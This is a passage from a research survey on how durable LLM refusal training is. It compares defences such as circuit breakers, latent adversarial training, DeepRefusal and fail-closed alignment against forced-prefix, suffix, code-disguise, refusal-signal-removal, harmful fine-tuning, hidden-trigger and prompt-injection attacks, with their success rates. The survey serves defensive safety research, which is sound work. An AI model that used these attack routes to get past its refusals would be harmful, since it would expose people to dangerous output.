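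Balashankar and colleagues have evidence that calibration makes the reward more robust. They added a stock refusal phrase to the preferred answers in the harmlessness data, then tested reward models on pairs where the phrase was in the rejected answer. Calibrated models stayed more accurate. This is puzzling because calibration preserves the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it shouldn't change which one scores higher. The improvement presumably comes from how they trained the calibrated model, and it doesn't show that the model detects rare harm.

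### Training for the wrong N or the wrong decoding procedure

A developer has to choose N before knowing how many times anyone will ask. A small mismatch between the two numbers seems tolerable. In the helpfulness experiments, which aimed to improve the best of N answers, e^(5u) did better at N = 2 and e^(10u) did better at N = 4, but both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32.

Large mismatches are more serious. In the idealised table above, the transformation suited to N = 4 leaves a 1.1% chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 draws, and about a 55% chance in 7,200. Training directly for N = 100 would need to start with a penalty proportional to (1 − u)^199. This penalty falls by 86% between the lowest rank and the first percentile, and a calibration set of 100 answers can't resolve ranks that finely.

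*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best model to train can depend on N, the number of samples. In its example with two conflicting rewards, training on the average produces a model that always gives the same compromise answer. The best model for best-of-N sampling spreads its answers towards both extremes, more so as N grows. The paper's method can optimise for several decoding procedures at once, either on average or for whichever does worst. At each step, it uses a group of samples to estimate how much a small increase in each answer's probability would improve the combined objective, then uses that estimate as the reward in a version of GRPO. A developer could use the method to train for the worst of 1, 10 and 100 answers together, although Takakura and colleagues designed it to serve conflicting preferences.

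InfAlign's existence proof covers any decoding procedure, but InfAlign-CTRL works only for procedures that select answers by their reward rank. Temperature, top-k and top-p select tokens by probability, and a forced prefix fixes an answer's opening words, so InfAlign-CTRL has no ready-made Φ for them. The forced prefix is the hardest case because the answers that follow it may be too rare for the model to sample at any practical N.

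## Does training on internal states protect refusals better than training on text?

A forced prefix and a rare sampled opening both change the rest of an answer through the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next. Training that disturbs or redirects these activations might therefore protect against many openings at once, including ones the model would never sample during training. This reasoning doesn't apply to the first token, because temperature, top-k and top-p act after the last layer and affect activations only through tokens already drawn. Training still has to change the final probabilities to make a harmful opening rarer.

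### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. Let a be the original model's activations on harmful text at a chosen layer, and a′ those of the model in training. On harmless text, call them b and b′. Training minimises

cₛ · max(0, cos(a, a′)) + cᵣ · ‖b − b′‖

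The cosine is 1 when a and a′ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At 0, the first term has no further effect. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

A model that already refuses well rarely gets far into a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues also trained on harmful answers without the requests that led to them. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so an interrupted answer may turn into gibberish rather than a refusal.

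With this training, the success rate of forced prefixes fell from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Scores on the MT-Bench conversation test barely changed, though the Llama model refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%.

Zou and colleagues argue that developers using the method don't need to anticipate attacks, because the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how someone elicited it. But developers do need to anticipate the kinds of harm. When the researchers trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against another category depended largely on how similar it was to the one used in training.

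### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, kept the refusal as the training target and made it harder to reach. For each harmful request x, with a refusal r and a harmful answer h, a search first finds the disturbance δ of the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely:

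δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises −log π(h | x; δ)

Training then minimises −log π(r | x; δ*), so the model learns to refuse even when the disturbance pushes it to comply. The limit ε keeps the disturbance from overwhelming the request. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed activations rather than input text because they expected activations to represent more abstract concepts, which would let one disturbance cover many wordings. They disturbed four layers, only at the positions of the request.

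The version for Llama-3-8B-Instruct also disturbed the numerical encoding of the input. It reduced the success rate of forced-prefix attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, while the same refusal training without disturbances reduced it to 13.5%. PAIR attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time with the disturbances and 14.3% without them. The score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and training took about nine times as much computation.

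### What the re-tests found

Circuit breakers soon looked weaker than in the original paper, which had reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for an attack that directly optimises the numerical encoding of the input. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved the search and reported rates of 51.7% on the Llama model and 57.2% on the Mistral model. Judging several answers per request as well raised the rate to 100% on both.

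The result shows that models with circuit breakers could still produce harmful answers, and that judging a single answer had hidden much of the problem. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless, because the same attack reached 100% on three models without them. The attack also needs access to the weights. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature 0.7, including one with circuit breakers and one trained on recovery examples. It found that greedy evaluation overstates robustness and that repeated sampling can change which model looks safest.

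Researchers still use both methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used the two together as a baseline, citing a benchmark in which circuit breaking was the best defence against tampering.

### Training without the refusal signal

Earlier research found that one pattern in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses, and that many successful attacks weaken this pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the pattern in random places during fine-tuning, so the model must learn to refuse even when the pattern is missing in some places.

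In each training pass, the procedure picks each layer with probability p, then picks each token position within those layers with probability p. At the chosen setting, p = 0.5, a given position in a given layer loses the signal a quarter of the time. In a model with 32 layers, a token loses it in eight layers on average, and almost never in all or none. The training loss is the one Qi and colleagues used for recovery examples, with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

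The next table gives attack success rates in per cent for forced prefixes, requests disguised as code and optimised suffixes, in that order.

| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusals | Recovery examples | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 86.8 / 87.1 / 24.0 | 82.7 / 58.8 / 62.0 | 3.0 / 46.7 / 50.0 | 0.6 / 45.7 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 2.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 30.1 / 49.0 / 34.0 | 64.5 / 0.4 / 42.0 | 0.2 / 1.2 / 20.0 | 5.4 / 42.1 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 6.0 |
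| Mistral-7B | 95.8 / 86.5 / 82.0 | 91.0 / 77.5 / 78.0 | 0.6 / 92.5 / 40.0 | 0.6 / 15.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 73.5 / 8.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5 / 89.6 / 46.0 | 10.0 / 73.9 / 40.0 | 0.2 / 73.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 9.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cuts attack success by about 95%, but the average reduction across all six attacks in their main results is about 91%. Two results lower that average. Requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral, and directly removing the refusal signal succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2.

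Recovery examples had already reduced the success rate of forced-prefix attacks to 3.0% or less on all four models, so DeepRefusal could improve little on that result. It did better than recovery examples against the other two attacks. The comparison is fair because both methods used the same training data.

An ablation on Llama3-8B separates the two ingredients:

| Training | Forced prefix | Disguised as code | Optimised suffix |
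| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62.0% |
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Signal removal only | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Removing the refusal signal during training gave no protection against forced prefixes. It provided most of the protection against disguised requests, but successful suffix attacks became rare only when it was combined with training on text. On this evidence, training on text and training on activations fix different weaknesses.

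DeepRefusal has moderate side effects. Llama3-8B's MMLU score stayed at about 64%, but its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. MT-Bench scores also dropped by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three models. Recovery examples alone caused similar drops, so the drops may come from the shared training data rather than the signal removal. Over-refusal on Llama3-8B rose from 20.0% with recovery examples alone to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. On Mistral, it fell from 36.0% with recovery examples to 8.5% with DeepRefusal.

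Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama3-8B's GSM8K score to 42.84%, and attribute the drop to the gibberish the method produces. But they report the same GSM8K and MMLU scores, to two decimal places, for Mistral with circuit breakers, which is probably a copying error. Zou and colleagues had found a drop of only half a point on a set of tests that included GSM8K.

### Building spare refusal signals

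DeepRefusal works with one refusal signal, chosen before training. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (February 2026) aims to create several, so that the model still refuses if any one of them is lost. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that denies access when part of it breaks.

Training runs in up to ten rounds. Each round

1. finds a signal whose loss would stop the current model from refusing,
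2. removes it, together with all the signals from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests, and
3. trains the model to refuse anyway.

On harmless requests nothing is missing, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Each round of training has to remove all the earlier signals as well as the newest one. Llama3-8B trained this way still refused 99% of harmful requests when the researchers removed all ten signals. A version trained by removing only the newest signal in each round also learned several signals, but they depended on one another, and attack success rose to 97% as the researchers removed them.

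Only the first five signals were clearly active on harmful requests, so describing the result as "ten independent signals" would overstate it. The paper suggests that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that a search for simple patterns doesn't detect.

The refusals in the training data come from the model itself. With this method, a model trained on another model's refusals could lower its loss by imitating their tone and structure instead of building a new refusal mechanism. But training on a model's own answers also preserves its faults. Llama2-7B already refused so many harmless requests that the researchers trained it on Llama3-8B's answers to borderline requests.

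The paper tested several defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures are averages over those models, and the first covers six attacks that rework the request. The last two columns add the other defences to the previous section's figures for 7,200 random variations of each request.

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | MT-Bench | Repeated attempts, Llama2-7B | Repeated attempts, Gemma2-2B |
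| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 28.4% | 7.6% | 6.6 | 98% | 82% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% | 4.9 | 58% | 12% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 38.8% | 5.9 | 20% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8 | 24% | 8% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 20.4% | 6.3 | 14% | 12% |

All three methods that work on activations beat recovery examples on average, but one model accounts for much of the gap. Recovery examples left attack success at 39.6% on Gemma2-9B, compared with an average of 4.0% on the other four models. The difference between fail-closed and latent adversarial training could be due to chance. Fail-closed training clearly did best on over-refusal, although its training data included 200 requests from XSTest and the test used only 50.

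The same paper reports that attacks succeeded against DeepRefusal more often than the 0.2% Xie and colleagues had reported. With the refusal signal removed, attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded 16.0% or 37.5% of the time, depending on how the researchers had identified the signal.

### Forced prefixes still need harmful text

Fail-closed training includes no harmful openings. It reduced the average success rate of forced prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7%, and to 5.5% or less on three models. But on Llama3-8B, the rate remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Xie and colleagues found almost the same rate on that model when they left harmful openings out of DeepRefusal.

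In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, forced prefixes succeeded 0.6% of the time against circuit breakers and 0.0% against latent adversarial training. Both methods include harmful answers in their losses. Circuit breakers change the activations along harmful text, and Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training has a term that makes the harmful answer less likely. Even without disturbances to the internal states, attacks on models given that refusal training succeeded 13.5% of the time, whereas training on ordinary refusals left the rate above 80% in Xie and colleagues' experiment.

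Protection against forced prefixes probably comes from training at positions after a harmful opening, whether the loss applies to words or to activations. Disturbing the activations while the model writes an ordinary refusal is not a reliable substitute. No experiment has isolated this factor across all the methods, and fail-closed training worked well on three other models, which shows that some models generalise further than Llama3-8B.

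### Where ordinary training puts refusal

If refusal depends on a few parts of a network, the training method may determine which parts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of training base models on text: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, an offline preference method related to DPO. Each cell gives attack success on WildJailbreak, attack success on StrongReject and over-refusal on XSTest, in per cent.

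| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 55.5 / 65.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 72.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 34.3 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 31.0 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3 / 6.7 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 7.9 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 1.2 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 0.0 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 3.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO resisted attacks best overall, but the comparison is less controlled than the paper suggests. The supervised methods used 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 safety examples, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs that apparently all came from the safety dataset. This difference in data alone could make a model refuse more.

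To see where refusal happens, Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless requests, one component at a time, and measured the effect on refusal. In Llama after supervised training, the strongest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. Attention heads move information between tokens. After training with reasoning, the strongest effects in all three models came from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Gemma, ORPO spread refusal almost evenly over the components tested.

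The researchers wanted three properties from a trained model: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety adjustments that leave general ability intact, and safety behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. No training method produced all three. In Gemma trained with ORPO, refusal was widely distributed, but the model refused 31.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, and editing a single attention head didn't fix this. Gemma trained with reasoning responded well to correction. Strengthening its refusal signal cut attack success by 18.8 points while knowledge scores held steady, but its refusal was unevenly distributed and its answers took more computation. In Llama with supervised training, the same kind of adjustment reduced accuracy on a set of knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero.

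Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, but that is too strong a word for a pattern in nine trained models of similar size. They used greedy decoding without forced prefixes. All nine models learned from text alone, so the result doesn't show whether training on activations could do better. Fail-closed training might make one of the conflicts worse, because a model that keeps refusing after losing ten signals would probably also resist a small edit meant to reduce its over-refusal.

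## Do the gains survive untested sampling settings and later fine-tuning?

Most published gains were measured right after training, under a few decoding settings. After release, operators compress the model or change its temperature, and customers fine-tune it on their own data. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring about compression but more worrying about fine-tuning, which can make a model much more dangerous even when it still refuses in tests that use greedy decoding.

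### What greedy tests leave out

Yuan and colleagues tested Decoupled Refusal Training only under greedy decoding, apart from a side check with sampling. Fu and colleagues also used only greedy decoding in their main harm tests of on-policy self-distillation. Such tests can't detect harm that appears once in ten or a hundred samples.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, propose a measure of what such a test misses. If G is the share of requests with a harmful greedy answer, and S the share with at least one harmful answer among k samples, the hidden share of the risk is

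(S − G) / S

The paper's example for Llama-3.1-8B has 6% harm under greedy decoding and 32% with eight samples, which gives a hidden share of 81%. The paper describes these figures as simulations, so the example only illustrates the formula.

The formula is more informative when applied to the reset-token results, which were measured with both greedy decoding and the worst of ten samples. Of the requests that failed within ten samples on Llama-3-8B, a greedy test would have missed 92% without resets and 91% with them. The training made the model much safer but barely changed this hidden share.

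### Temperature and quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested whether quantization weakens refusals, alone or together with a higher temperature. They ran nine instruction-tuned models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Six other models judged the roughly 322,000 answers.

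Quantizing to 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature mattered more, though it mainly affected how consistent the models' decisions were. Average attack success often changed only modestly, but in vulnerable models the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0. This fits Larsen's finding that flips became more common as temperature rose, while outright compliance was lowest at 1.0.

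Prasad and Pal also tested whether 4-bit quantization and higher temperature make each other's effect on safety worse. Suppose 4-bit weights alone add 3 points to attack success and a higher temperature alone adds 4. The two reinforce each other if together they add more than 7. Their index of this excess ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the separate ones. They conclude that quantizing a strongly aligned model can be reasonable, but that safety claims at higher temperatures should include results from several samples per request.

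The study covers ordinary instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether recovery training or any other specialised defence survives quantization. It also tests temperatures only up to 1.0, slightly below the 1.1 recommended for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct.

*Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair the safety of quantized models, samples 49 answers per request under different decoding settings. In one of its examples, the answer was safe at a temperature of 0.9 but harmful at 0.7. Lower temperatures aren't always safer, as this example suggests, but we can't tell from a single pair of sampled answers whether the difference came from temperature or chance.

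### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks all at once. One concern is whether an unsafe draft model could make the output less safe.

Under strict checking, the draft model shouldn't change how often the large model complies. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gives it d, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/d). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model gave less probability than the large model did. Suppose the large model has a 1% chance of complying and the draft model has a 50% chance. The software accepts a complying draft 2% of the time and otherwise replaces it with a refusal, so the final chance of compliance is 50% × 2%, or 1%, the same as without the draft model. Some systems relax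 the check to save time and lose this guarantee.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, found that speculative decoding caused no detectable change in safety under greedy decoding. With strict checking, 90.7% of 2,859 outputs were identical to those of the large model alone, and the safety label changed in 10 cases (0.35%). Replacing the ordinary draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers left all 4,006 outputs unchanged.

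Relaxed checking made no significant difference either, although the tests for each pair of models could have missed effects smaller than about 7 or 8 points. Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures, where relaxed checking could probably change the output more.

### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions in parallel over several steps. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues compared this process with left-to-right sampling in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models* (ICML 2026). They concluded that the sampling method plays a central role in refusal, separate from the model's learned representations. In some harmful outputs, the model's internal signals also showed an incomplete recovery that was not visible in the text.

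Safety training methods designed for left-to-right models may not work for diffusion models. A recovery example teaches a model to refuse after a harmful passage, but a diffusion model can generate the refusal and the harmful passage at the same time.

### Compliant leakage

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer's data may contain harmful examples. *Booster* is a defence that prepares the model for this before release. It trains the model to refuse while making it harder to learn from harmful data, by minimising

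f(w) + λ · ( h(w) − h(w′) ), with w′ = w − α · ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers, w is the model's weights, and w′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The bracketed term measures how much the model learns from that step, and λ sets how strongly training discourages such learning.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, also from ICML 2026, identifies a failure of this defence called compliant leakage. After harmful fine-tuning, the defended model still looks safe under greedy decoding but fails under sampling. Probability shifts from refusal tokens to complying ones, but a refusal token remains the most probable.

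Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of the refusal token from 0.95 to 0.55, and a single complying token has the remaining 0.45. The table shows how often the model would then begin to comply.

| Decoding strategy | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.2 | under 0.0001% | 26.8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.5% | 42.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 45% |
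| Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 | 0% | 45% |
| At least once in 10 answers at temperature 1 | 40.1% | 99.7% |

Even at a temperature of 0.2, the model complies in more than a quarter of its answers. Top-p sampling removed the complying token before fine-tuning but keeps it afterwards, because the refusal token's probability no longer reaches 90% by itself. A greedy test would show no change until that probability fell below 50%, and would then show complete failure.

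Booster's penalty misses the leak because it covers only one attack step and works token by token, whereas a real attack takes many steps. The paper's remedy, applied during fine-tuning, directly penalises the leakage over the whole sequence of simulated attack steps, and the paper reports consistently less harm under sampling. The drawback is that a developer applies Booster once, before release, but would presumably have to apply the new defence in every customer's fine-tuning run.

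*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested Booster with random sampling. Before harmful fine-tuning, the Booster model and the models with the two other defences in the comparison refused every harmful request. Afterwards, the Booster model refused 50% of them, and a model with a hybrid of Booster and an earlier defence called Vaccine refused 20%. But the hybrid model's answers were less harmful by an automatic moderation score.

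The ranking by refusals is unreliable because a second run of the same configuration gave 40% instead of 20%. The result still shows that pre-release tests can miss differences that appear after fine-tuning. It doesn't measure compliant leakage, which would require greedy results from the same fine-tuned models.

### Constraining the first tokens

Fine-tuning on harmful data changes the first few tokens most, so Qi and colleagues tried to hold those tokens in place. Their loss for a training answer y is

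−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) )

where q is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss resists change at position t. The gradient is that of ordinary supervised training, multiplied at each token by

2 / (1 + r^βₜ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its original one. The weight starts at 1 and fades as the token becomes more likely, the reverse of the weight in negative preference optimization.

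Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore keep learning from most of a customer's answer but soon stops learning from the opening.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent after fine-tuning. Before it, they were below 2% for both models.

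| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary | Llama-2-7B-Chat, constrained | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, ordinary | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Persona of absolute obedience | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
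| Harmless database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmless mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The constraint prevented most of the damage. Scores on the three harmless tasks were at most 1.6 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, except for Llama's mathematics score, which fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

The method works only if the provider controls the training, so it can't protect weights that someone fine-tunes on their own computer. It also does little to stop harmful data from changing what the model writes after a longer forced opening, because the constraint is weak from the sixth token on.

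Recovery training gave some protection without any constraint. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe, though in several cases less so than the original. Likewise, the on-policy student in *Can Native Safety Travel?* kept more of its safety after mathematics training than the off-policy one.

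### How much do single runs vary?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can affect safety differently from one run to the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, five times each with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. Results from repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning.

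The same experiments compared temperature 0 with temperature 0.7. The fine-tuned Llama models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, while temperature made no visible difference for Mistral. But the ranges for the five Llama models overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one could have reached the opposite conclusion. So a difference of a few points between two defences, each fine-tuned once, is weak evidence that either is better.

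### Refusals that turn harmful later

*No, of Course I Can!* shows that fine-tuning can bypass defences that protect only the first few tokens of a response by changing what follows them.

The full results from Tian et al. suggest how often a promising opening can mislead. After harmful fine-tuning of their coding model, they grouped 110 harmful requests by the model's probability of opening with a refusal.

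| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Harmful content followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

In the last group, 69% of the requests led to harm, whereas no more than about 10% should have if the opening settled the outcome. This differs from compliant leakage because the refusal opening stays likely and the answer turns harmful afterwards. The size of the effect depends partly on which tokens count as refusal openings, since a word such as "I" can begin either a refusal or a harmful answer.

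The SafeHold defence adds two terms to the provider's fine-tuning loss and uses only eight trusted safety examples. The first term keeps the whole next-token distribution at the start of the answer close to the original model's, and the second trains the model on the complete refusal.

SafeHold lowered average attack success by 72 points compared with undefended fine-tuning, with an over-refusal rate of 2.7% on XSTest. Using both terms worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. Because the first term covers every token in the vocabulary, it should also limit compliant leakage. However, the second term trains on refusals from their beginning, so it does not train the model to recover from a forced harmful opening.

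A provider can also remove harmful examples before fine-tuning. In *GradShield* (2026), harmful fine-tuning raised attack success from 4% to 100%, but filtering the data first held it to 7%. The researchers had made every harmful answer begin with the same agreeable sentence to test whether the filter relied on the opening, and it still worked. A filter also has to catch harmful examples from outside the customer's own field, because Tian et al. found that general harmful examples damaged refusals of malicious coding requests even more than harmful code did. Removing harmful examples does not prevent the smaller safety losses that harmless data can cause.

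### What developers disclose

Developers publish some related results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefills, which force a response to begin with given text. How much the prefill result matters in practice depends on whether the service accepts prefills.

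Some cards also show how risk grows with repeated attempts, although for a different kind of failure called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

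If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, as with the harmful requests in the sampling studies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Repeated injection attempts aren't the same as sampling many answers to one harmful request, so these figures don't show how often the models' refusals would fail.

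Reported results can also reflect safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of the same model, and Fable 5 has extra classifiers that detect dangerous topics. Anthropic chooses which version to evaluate for each test and states its choice. Because a classifier can stop a harmful answer whatever decoding strategy produced it, only results without such safeguards can show whether training made the model's own refusals more robust.
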